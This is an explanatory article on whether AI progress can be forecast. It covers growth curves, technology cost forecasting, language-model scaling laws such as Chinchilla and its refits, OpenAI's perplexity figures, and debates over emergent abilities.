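# Can the progress of AI systems be predicted from past trends?

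## What would make AI progress predictable?

Forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) means using the record of past systems to estimate what later systems will be able to do, and when. Most of that record now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) that this training takes. They measure its immediate result as loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Users care about what the model can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic checks, and a model's task score is the share it gets right.

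Whether anyone can predict AI progress depends on which prediction they have in mind, and at least four go under that name.

The most modest prediction is of a planned model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next word. A developer about to start a large training run already knows how much compute and data it will use, and can estimate the loss from those figures with a fitted formula called a scaling law. This estimate doesn't depend on the date. Predicting the model's score on a given task also requires knowing how loss translates into success at that task, because a model that predicts the next word slightly better may or may not have become able to repair software.

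Predicting the overall capability of the best system at a given date is a different task because it depends on budgets, chip supply, and whether somebody finds a better training method. The forecast is therefore partly about what companies will decide to do. It also requires an agreed measure of overall capability.

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as matching people at most paid work, a forecaster chooses a level of capability and estimates the year AI will reach it. The estimate depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND with prose drafted mostly by language models, cites an expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap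 is reasonable, because full automation requires businesses to deploy the machines as well as engineers to build them, but a headline that reports only "the experts' date" could be referring to either year.

Evidence for one of these predictions is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a developer could forecast loss to three decimal places and still have no idea what year AI will be able to run a company.

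### The shapes of the curves

In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent, y = a·x^(−b), so every tenfold increase in x changes y by the same proportion. If b is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about a fifth, and cutting it by another fifth takes ten times more compute again. On ordinary axes, this curve drops steeply and then flattens, which is easy to mistake for a technology reaching its limits. The curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

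An exponential, y = A·e^(kt), grows by the same factor in equal periods of time, so it has a fixed doubling time. It forms a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. On ordinary axes it looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, illustrates this with an empty Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water. If the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool is about 1.5% full after five minutes and overflows after six.

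A logistic curve starts like an exponential and ends at a ceiling, so that it traces an S on ordinary axes. With a logarithmic vertical axis it climbs in a straight line and then bends over to flat. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as a rule for growth:

dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial proportional growth rate, and the bracketed term lowers the growth rate as y rises. This slowdown is hard to forecast because it is small at first. When y is at 1% of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is still 99% of its initial value, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. It falls to half only when y reaches half the ceiling, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. Anyone with data from only the first tenth of the curve has to detect a 10% fall in that rate, which ordinary noise can easily hide.

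Three noise-free points would determine a logistic curve completely, but growth may not slow in the way a logistic assumes. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves whose growth rate stays constant until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point the curves are exactly exponential, so two with quite different ceilings can be identical, and even infinitely many noise-free measurements could not distinguish them. Noise makes the ceiling hard to estimate even when the curve is a true logistic. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle part of the curve.

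S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the ceiling too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the fits typically place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level, whenever the fit is made. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have kept predicting an imminent world peak since then, while production kept rising. A paper of July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak in late October of that year, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound.

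Exponential growth is not a safe default assumption. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* describes the opposite failure, in which models that assume exponential growth greatly overestimate the size of an epidemic because they leave out interventions and changes in behaviour. There is a similar debate about AI. The evaluation group METR interpreted the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same series, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with new statistical models.

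AI progress would be easier to predict if forecasters knew its upper limit or growth rate from something other than the trend itself. Some limits are known, since a disease cannot infect more people than there are and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and this leaves the forecaster less to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues tested how well a limit can be estimated by drawing five slightly noisy points from the rising half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the true growth rate was given. Both averages are close to 1, but the set-up excluded any ceiling above 2, and a real forecaster gets one trial instead of the average of 500. There is no agreed ceiling for the general capability of AI systems.

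### What counts as a successful forecast

Several curves can fit the same past data and diverge afterwards, so a good fit is weak evidence that a forecast will be right. A forecast shows skill when it is more accurate than a simple baseline, such as "no change" or "the past rate continues". A correct prediction that next year's best AI system will outscore this year's beats only the "no change" baseline.

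Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is slow, so forecasters also use back-tests (or hindcasts). They give a method only the data up to some past date, then compare its output with what happened next. This catches methods that only memorise the past, but the forecaster already knows what happened, and that may have influenced their choice of method or cases.

Forecasts given as probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the events to which a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of these among the main weaknesses of forecasting about human-level AI. Because such a milestone happens only once, nobody can build a track record on it alone, so it makes sense to look at technologies with decades of history.

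### How predictable other technologies have been

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the broadest early test. It compared six formulas against yearly production and inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. The two famous formulas were Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, in the generalised form used here, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power law of cumulative production, on the idea that producers learn from experience. The other four were a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based on annual production (economies of scale), and two combinations.

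For each technology, Nagy and colleagues chose a past year, fitted each formula only to the earlier data, forecast the later years and recorded the error on a logarithmic scale. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. With base-10 logarithms, this means a typical miss of a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. The economist William Nordhaus's combination of the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

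Moore's law and Wright's law explain falling costs very differently, but they perform almost equally because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Sahal had shown earlier that if cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then eliminating t leaves cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. The data could therefore hardly distinguish the two. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws' errors mostly have the same sign and similar size. Their predictions differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. Wright's law then predicts that the fall in cost will change pace, while Moore's law predicts that it will continue as before.

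If a measure of AI progress follows a power law in training compute, and compute grows exponentially, the measure will also follow an exponential over time, but only while compute keeps growing at that rate. A straight line on a log plot of progress over time can therefore result from growth in spending on compute.

### How fast the uncertainty grows

To plan around a trend one needs error bars, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived them from a simple model. Let y be the logarithm of cost. Each year it moves by a constant drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

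y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A bad year shifts the starting point for every year after it. The usual practice is to draw a line through the points, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure and assumes cost will return to the line.

Now forecast τ years ahead by extending the average change over the last m years. Two things go wrong. Future shocks pile up, which contributes τK² to the variance of the error. And the estimated drift is itself slightly off: its variance is K²/m, the mistake repeats every year, and after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Together:

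variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Once the forecast covers a longer period than the past record (τ > m), the second term is larger than the first, and not knowing the true slope becomes the bigger problem.

For transistors, for example, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Cost falls by about 39% a year, and the central forecast for ten years out is about 1/148 of today's cost. The table shows the width of a one-standard-deviation band around the forecast, which should contain the outcome about two times in three. A band of 2 runs from half the forecast to double it.

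| Years ahead | Band with 5 past yearly changes | Band with 30 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 11 | 4.0 |

The length of the record makes almost no difference to a forecast of next year's transistor cost, but it matters at ten years. A forecaster with five years of data should expect the cost in ten years to be between about 1/40 and 1/550 of today's, which is a factor of about 3.7 either side of the central estimate. Two-thirds of that variance comes from not knowing the slope. Transistor costs also fall fairly steadily, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be noisier. For DNA sequencing (drift −0.84, K of 0.83), the same ten-year forecast from five years of data has a range of a factor of about 94 either side.

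A steep trend can give a usable date for a milestone even when its estimate of the level in a particular year is useless, provided that the milestone is a known point on the curve. At the transistor's rate of progress, being wrong about the level by a factor of 3.7 puts the date off by about 2.6 years in either direction. For DNA sequencing, the corresponding figure is about 5.4 years.

Farmer and Lafond back-tested the formula on 53 technologies, mostly with m = 5, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula requires, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. They attributed this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and once they allowed for the carry-over, the spread of errors matched the theory closely. This match should be treated with some caution because they chose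 the strength of the carry-over to fit those same errors, but that single number worked for thousands of forecasts across the whole range of horizons. The correction would widen the transistor's ten-year band from 3.7 to roughly 6. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K, which adds further uncertainty.

The method can give a useful forecast when the record is long. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules to estimate a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

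The evidence is mixed on whether trend forecasts are biased in one direction. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, but they found no significant bias at horizons up to eleven years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

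A more serious reservation is that Farmer and Lafond selected technologies using data a forecaster would not have had at the time. They began with 66 and removed 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The published errors therefore describe how well trends extrapolate for technologies that turned out to have a trend of improvement.

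AI progress is also harder to predict because its units of measurement don't last. A kilowatt-hour means the same thing in every decade, and Nagy and colleagues included only technologies that kept the same functional unit throughout. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. With only two years of data (m = 2), the variance of a five-year forecast is three times what it would be with thirty years of data. Testing more models within those two years hardly helps, because the estimated drift of a random walk depends only on the first and last points and the time between them. A longer record requires combining different benchmarks, and the forecast then also depends on how they are combined.

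## How reliably does more training compute reduce a language model's error?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that gave that token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30. Developers average the loss over a large body of text. Some report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, which is the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

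### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, ran the largest early test, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They split large datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of data once there was enough data for the model to do better than guessing.

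As training data grew, error fell with an exponent of about 0.30 in speech recognition but only 0.066 in word-level language modelling. At those rates, halving the error takes about ten times as much data for speech and nearly 40,000 times as much for language. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so researchers could find the actual values only by measuring them.

Better designs lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope. For instance, switching to a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) reduced the error of character-level language models by about 5% at every data size. If this holds generally, a developer can save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the best one to keep its proportional lead on large ones.

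On the largest datasets, some models' error drifted above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of badly chosen training settings, tuned further, and closed much of the gap. The extra tuning was sensible, but it makes the result a little less impressive, because the power law describes well-tuned training and people who expect a straight line will keep tuning until their results fit one.

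*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) studied the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The models ranged from just 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to 1.5 billion, and learned from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two limited the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute cut it by about 11%, and this trend held across eight orders of magnitude. Using many thin layers or a few wide ones made little difference to the loss.

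Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the trend but knew that it had to come, because a pure power law falls toward zero and no model can predict human writing perfectly. Their formulas also contradicted each other at large enough scales, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this conflict would begin at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. In 2020 that was orders of magnitude more compute than their experiments had used, but Gopher, a model that DeepMind described in 2021, used about two-thirds of that amount.

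### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that most people now mean by "scaling law" comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and described their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

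Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Training compute is about 6ND, because each parameter is used in about two arithmetic operations to process a token and about four more to calculate how the parameter should be adjusted. Ten times the compute therefore allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The penalties then fall to about 0.06 and 0.12, and the loss falls to 1.86.

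Ten times the compute reduced the total error by only 4%, but no model could have removed 1.69 of the original 1.94. The avoidable part fell from 0.25 to 0.17, or by 29%, and every further tenfold increase removes about the same share of what remains. The formula doesn't show whether a 29% cut in avoidable error makes a model more useful.

### How Kaplan and colleagues misjudged the split

A developer can use more compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended using most of the added compute for size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.4 times larger and used only 1.9 times as much text. Other developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each trained on roughly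 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Their formula shows that Gopher had too little data for its size, attributing 0.05 of its loss of 1.99 to limited size and 0.25 to limited data. For Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained with about the same compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.94.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, so the loss partway through, while the rate is still high, is worse than the final loss of a run planned to stop there. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for one fixed length and used measurements from partway through, which made short training look worse than it is. The distortion is largest at small compute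 budgets, where the best runs are short. Small models with long training look best at those budgets as a result, so the ideal model size seems to climb steeply as budgets grow. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

This diagnosis may have been wrong even though the new recipe was right. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its errors one at a time. Kaplan had miscounted the compute in the model's last layer, used a warm-up phase that was too long for small models, and chosen optimiser settings that didn't suit every size. Fixing these errors brought the result into line with Hoffmann's, and lowering the learning rate carefully was not essential.

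*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the newer recipe reaches the same loss as Kaplan's with 1.75 times less compute for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times less for one on the scale of Google's PaLM. Kaplan's smooth curves did not reveal this inefficiency. A straight line on a log plot is good evidence that a method scales steadily, but it doesn't show whether another method would do better.

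Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why a single ratio can work at all. Minimising the loss for a fixed compute budget gives a best ratio that varies as

D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

where C is the compute budget. When α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio barely changes with budget. How large it is depends on the data and the type of model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues got an ideal size of 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method and 73 billion with another. Diffusion language models, which fill in gaps across a passage instead of writing from left to right, have similar exponents to Chinchilla's but need 2.2 to 6.7 times more training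 data at the same budget, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users will therefore often train a smaller model on far more text, even though a larger model trained with the same compute would have a lower loss.

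### What happened when others checked the fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways, and the estimate based on the formula disagreed with the other two. It recommended 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, which leaves enough compute for about 60 tokens per parameter, whereas they trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

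In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered the data points from the charts in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the same formula again. They found that the published constants fitted those points poorly and that the published uncertainty was implausibly small. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require more than 600,000 training runs.

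Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Under this fit, the best use of Gopher's compute budget is a model with about 70 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what DeepMind built. The same form of equation still fit the data, but its constants were different, which changed the recommended model size and number of training tokens.

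The next table compares the losses that the two sets of constants predict when a developer starts from Chinchilla and divides additional compute equally between size and data.

| Training compute | Loss with published constants | Loss with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times more | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times more | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 times more | 1.78 | 1.86 |

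The two formulas' predictions are within 2% of each other at Chinchilla's scale and diverge at larger scales. Even Chinchilla is larger than any model in the experiments used for both fits, which went up to about 16 billion parameters. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula predicts a loss slightly below 1.82, which is below the minimum that the refitted formula allows for any model. This minimum, the constant E, is hard to estimate for the same reason as the ceiling of an S-curve, because it is mostly an extrapolation.

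### Predictions made in advance

Chinchilla was a partial test of whether these methods could predict the performance of a model that didn't exist yet. In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the best model size at nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10^21 FLOP. They predicted that at Gopher's budget, about 190 times larger, a model around a quarter of Gopher's size would beat it. Chinchilla, the model they trained to check this, did better than Gopher on every section of a large collection of test texts. However, they hadn't predicted by how much, and Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new split between model size and training data. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

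OpenAI made a more demanding prediction for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve to small models trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute. The curve had the form L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is a floor like Chinchilla's E. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and tested it on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

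That is remarkable for a forecast across four orders of magnitude, and few of the technologies in the previous section offer anything like it. But there are reasons to discount it somewhat. OpenAI chose to publish a success, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar forecasts failed. It also kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. And the curve only predicts how a larger model built with the same method will perform, while developers change their methods constantly.

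*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and notes that simple scaling laws have broken down in some cases.

### Why the curves might be so regular

The extrapolation would be easier to trust if someone could explain why it works. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear, and adds that explanations for simpler error measures are hard to apply to the loss that language models use.

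One of the two leading ideas treats learning as drawing a map. If the meaningful variation in text has d dimensions, and a model with N parameters can divide this space into a number of cells proportional to N, then the width of each cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the error within a cell depends on a power of its width, total error is a power law in N, with an exponent that gets smaller as d gets larger. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives an exponent of about 4/d for typical cases. On this view, a language model's error would fall slowly as models grow because language varies in so many ways.

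The other idea treats learning as collecting skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that prediction relies on a great many separate skills and that models learn the most useful ones first. If text requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest. The total frequency of those remaining skills is proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. A model can learn each skill suddenly while its average error over thousands of skills falls smoothly.

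Both accounts are plausible, and both could be partly true. But it is hard to measure the dimension of human writing, or the frequency of every skill in it, without first looking at the scaling curve, so in practice researchers still estimate the exponents by fitting the curve. Forecasters therefore have a trend that has held over a wide range of compute, but no independent way to know where it will stop.

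### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

All of these results concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers of reasoning models then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage has no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula that has been used for years, but researchers have now made a serious attempt to develop one.

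Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solved, and fitted an S-curve:

P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

P₀ is the success rate at the start and P_max is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers combined the training choices that worked best into a recipe named ScaleRL. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. In both cases, the continued runs stayed close to the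 predicted curves.

This is encouraging, but an extrapolation by a factor of two or three is far smaller than GPT-4's factor of 10,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve describes success on problems of the same kind.

The most useful finding for forecasters is probably that some choices of method changed the ceiling, P_max, while others changed only how quickly the model improved. A recipe could therefore lead early in training and finish behind, so in reinforcement learning a short trial that compares only current scores can pick the wrong one. Hestness and colleagues had not seen this in 2017, when better designs moved the curve without changing its slope.

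### OpenAI's record of its own models

Scaling experiments compare models that differ only in size, data and compute. They don't show how fast loss has fallen in practice, where companies change their methods and budgets at the same time. Developers have mostly kept their loss figures secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November 2026. Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity, which is calculated from loss, as a common measure, and to agree on levels that no company will pass until it can monitor its models better.

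According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. These scores can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary writing and the tokens are different.

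The decline was very uneven. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and to a smaller degree to AI systems that help with the research.

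Some of this shape may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict one at a time. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, and real progress could look like a plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he probably has no more information than anyone else outside OpenAI.

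With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft used the same test text and tokeniser and reported an error of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, the only directly comparable figure from outside OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the figure for the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested measuring error per byte of text instead for companies with different tokenisers.

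The series is a weak test of scaling laws because it doesn't include compute figures, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, which is the score a perfect predictor would get on this code. If the floor is 0.5, OpenAI has removed 37% of GPT-4's avoidable error. If it is 0.7, OpenAI has removed 71%, and little is left to remove.

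The series is more useful as evidence of how much a loss curve can miss. While the loss stayed almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models learned to work through long problems before answering and became far more capable. Pachocki writes that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Anyone tracking only the loss would have concluded that progress had almost stopped. A low loss also doesn't make a model truthful, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* credits to Google DeepMind researchers.

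Even when loss and ability improve together, researchers can't tell from the loss which ability will come next. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when the model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. He says nobody could have known beforehand that this would happen at that value. He expects another set of major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

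## Can the next model's score on a particular task be predicted?

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

By 2022 developers could forecast a model's loss fairly well, but their new models' abilities kept surprising them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody can predict such an ability by extending the scores of smaller models, because those scores stay at the level of chance.

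On one test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP. A forecaster who used one family's threshold to predict the other's would therefore have been wrong by a factor of about five.

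Flat scores also misled people about why models failed a task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the model's design and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla later failed the test too. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, then scored above chance with the same general design as GPT-3, which showed that the task had only needed a larger model.

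Alyssa Vance ran a more general test in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. If some tasks are easier for language models to learn than others, a large gain on a task from a small model to a medium one should be followed by another large gain from the medium model to a large one. Vance compared successive gains on each task using published scores for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, and found almost no correlation. For PaLM's models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the first gain explained about 4% of the variation in the second.

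Readers objected that the scores were noisy. Many subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, have only about 100 questions, so a model that should get half of them right will often score five points higher or lower by luck. Vance replied that noise would make the correlation negative, because a lucky score for the medium model makes the first gain look too large and the second too small. If each score has an independent error with variance σ²,

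covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains − σ²

Noise alone would give a correlation of −0.5, and Vance did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models. But the equation also weakens her conclusion because, as one commenter pointed out, a correlation near zero implies just enough real signal to cancel the noise. Vance thought it unlikely that the two would cancel every time.

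If each task's score follows an S-curve, the last gain is also a poor guide to the next one. A score can rise quickly in the middle of the curve, with more improvement to come, or just below its ceiling, with almost no room left to improve. Vance's result is good evidence against predicting a large gain on a task just because the last gain was large, but a better forecasting rule might still exist.

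### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues noticed that on six of the emergent tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) built on this observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of the jumps came from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

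Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

A family of models that improves steadily from 0.90 to 0.99 per token goes from almost never getting a 50-token answer right to getting most of them right. Because a token's loss is −log(p), an answer of L tokens has

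accuracy = p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Small tests exaggerate the jump in scores. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, which makes it look completely incapable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3 doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported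 any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This is convincing about arithmetic, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. People who want a working program can't use one in which only 49 of 50 tokens are right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Predicting that score from accuracy per token magnifies any error in the per-token estimate. On a 50-token answer, a forecaster who expects 0.99 per token when the truth is 0.98 will predict a score of 61% when the actual score is 36%. This calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real answers.

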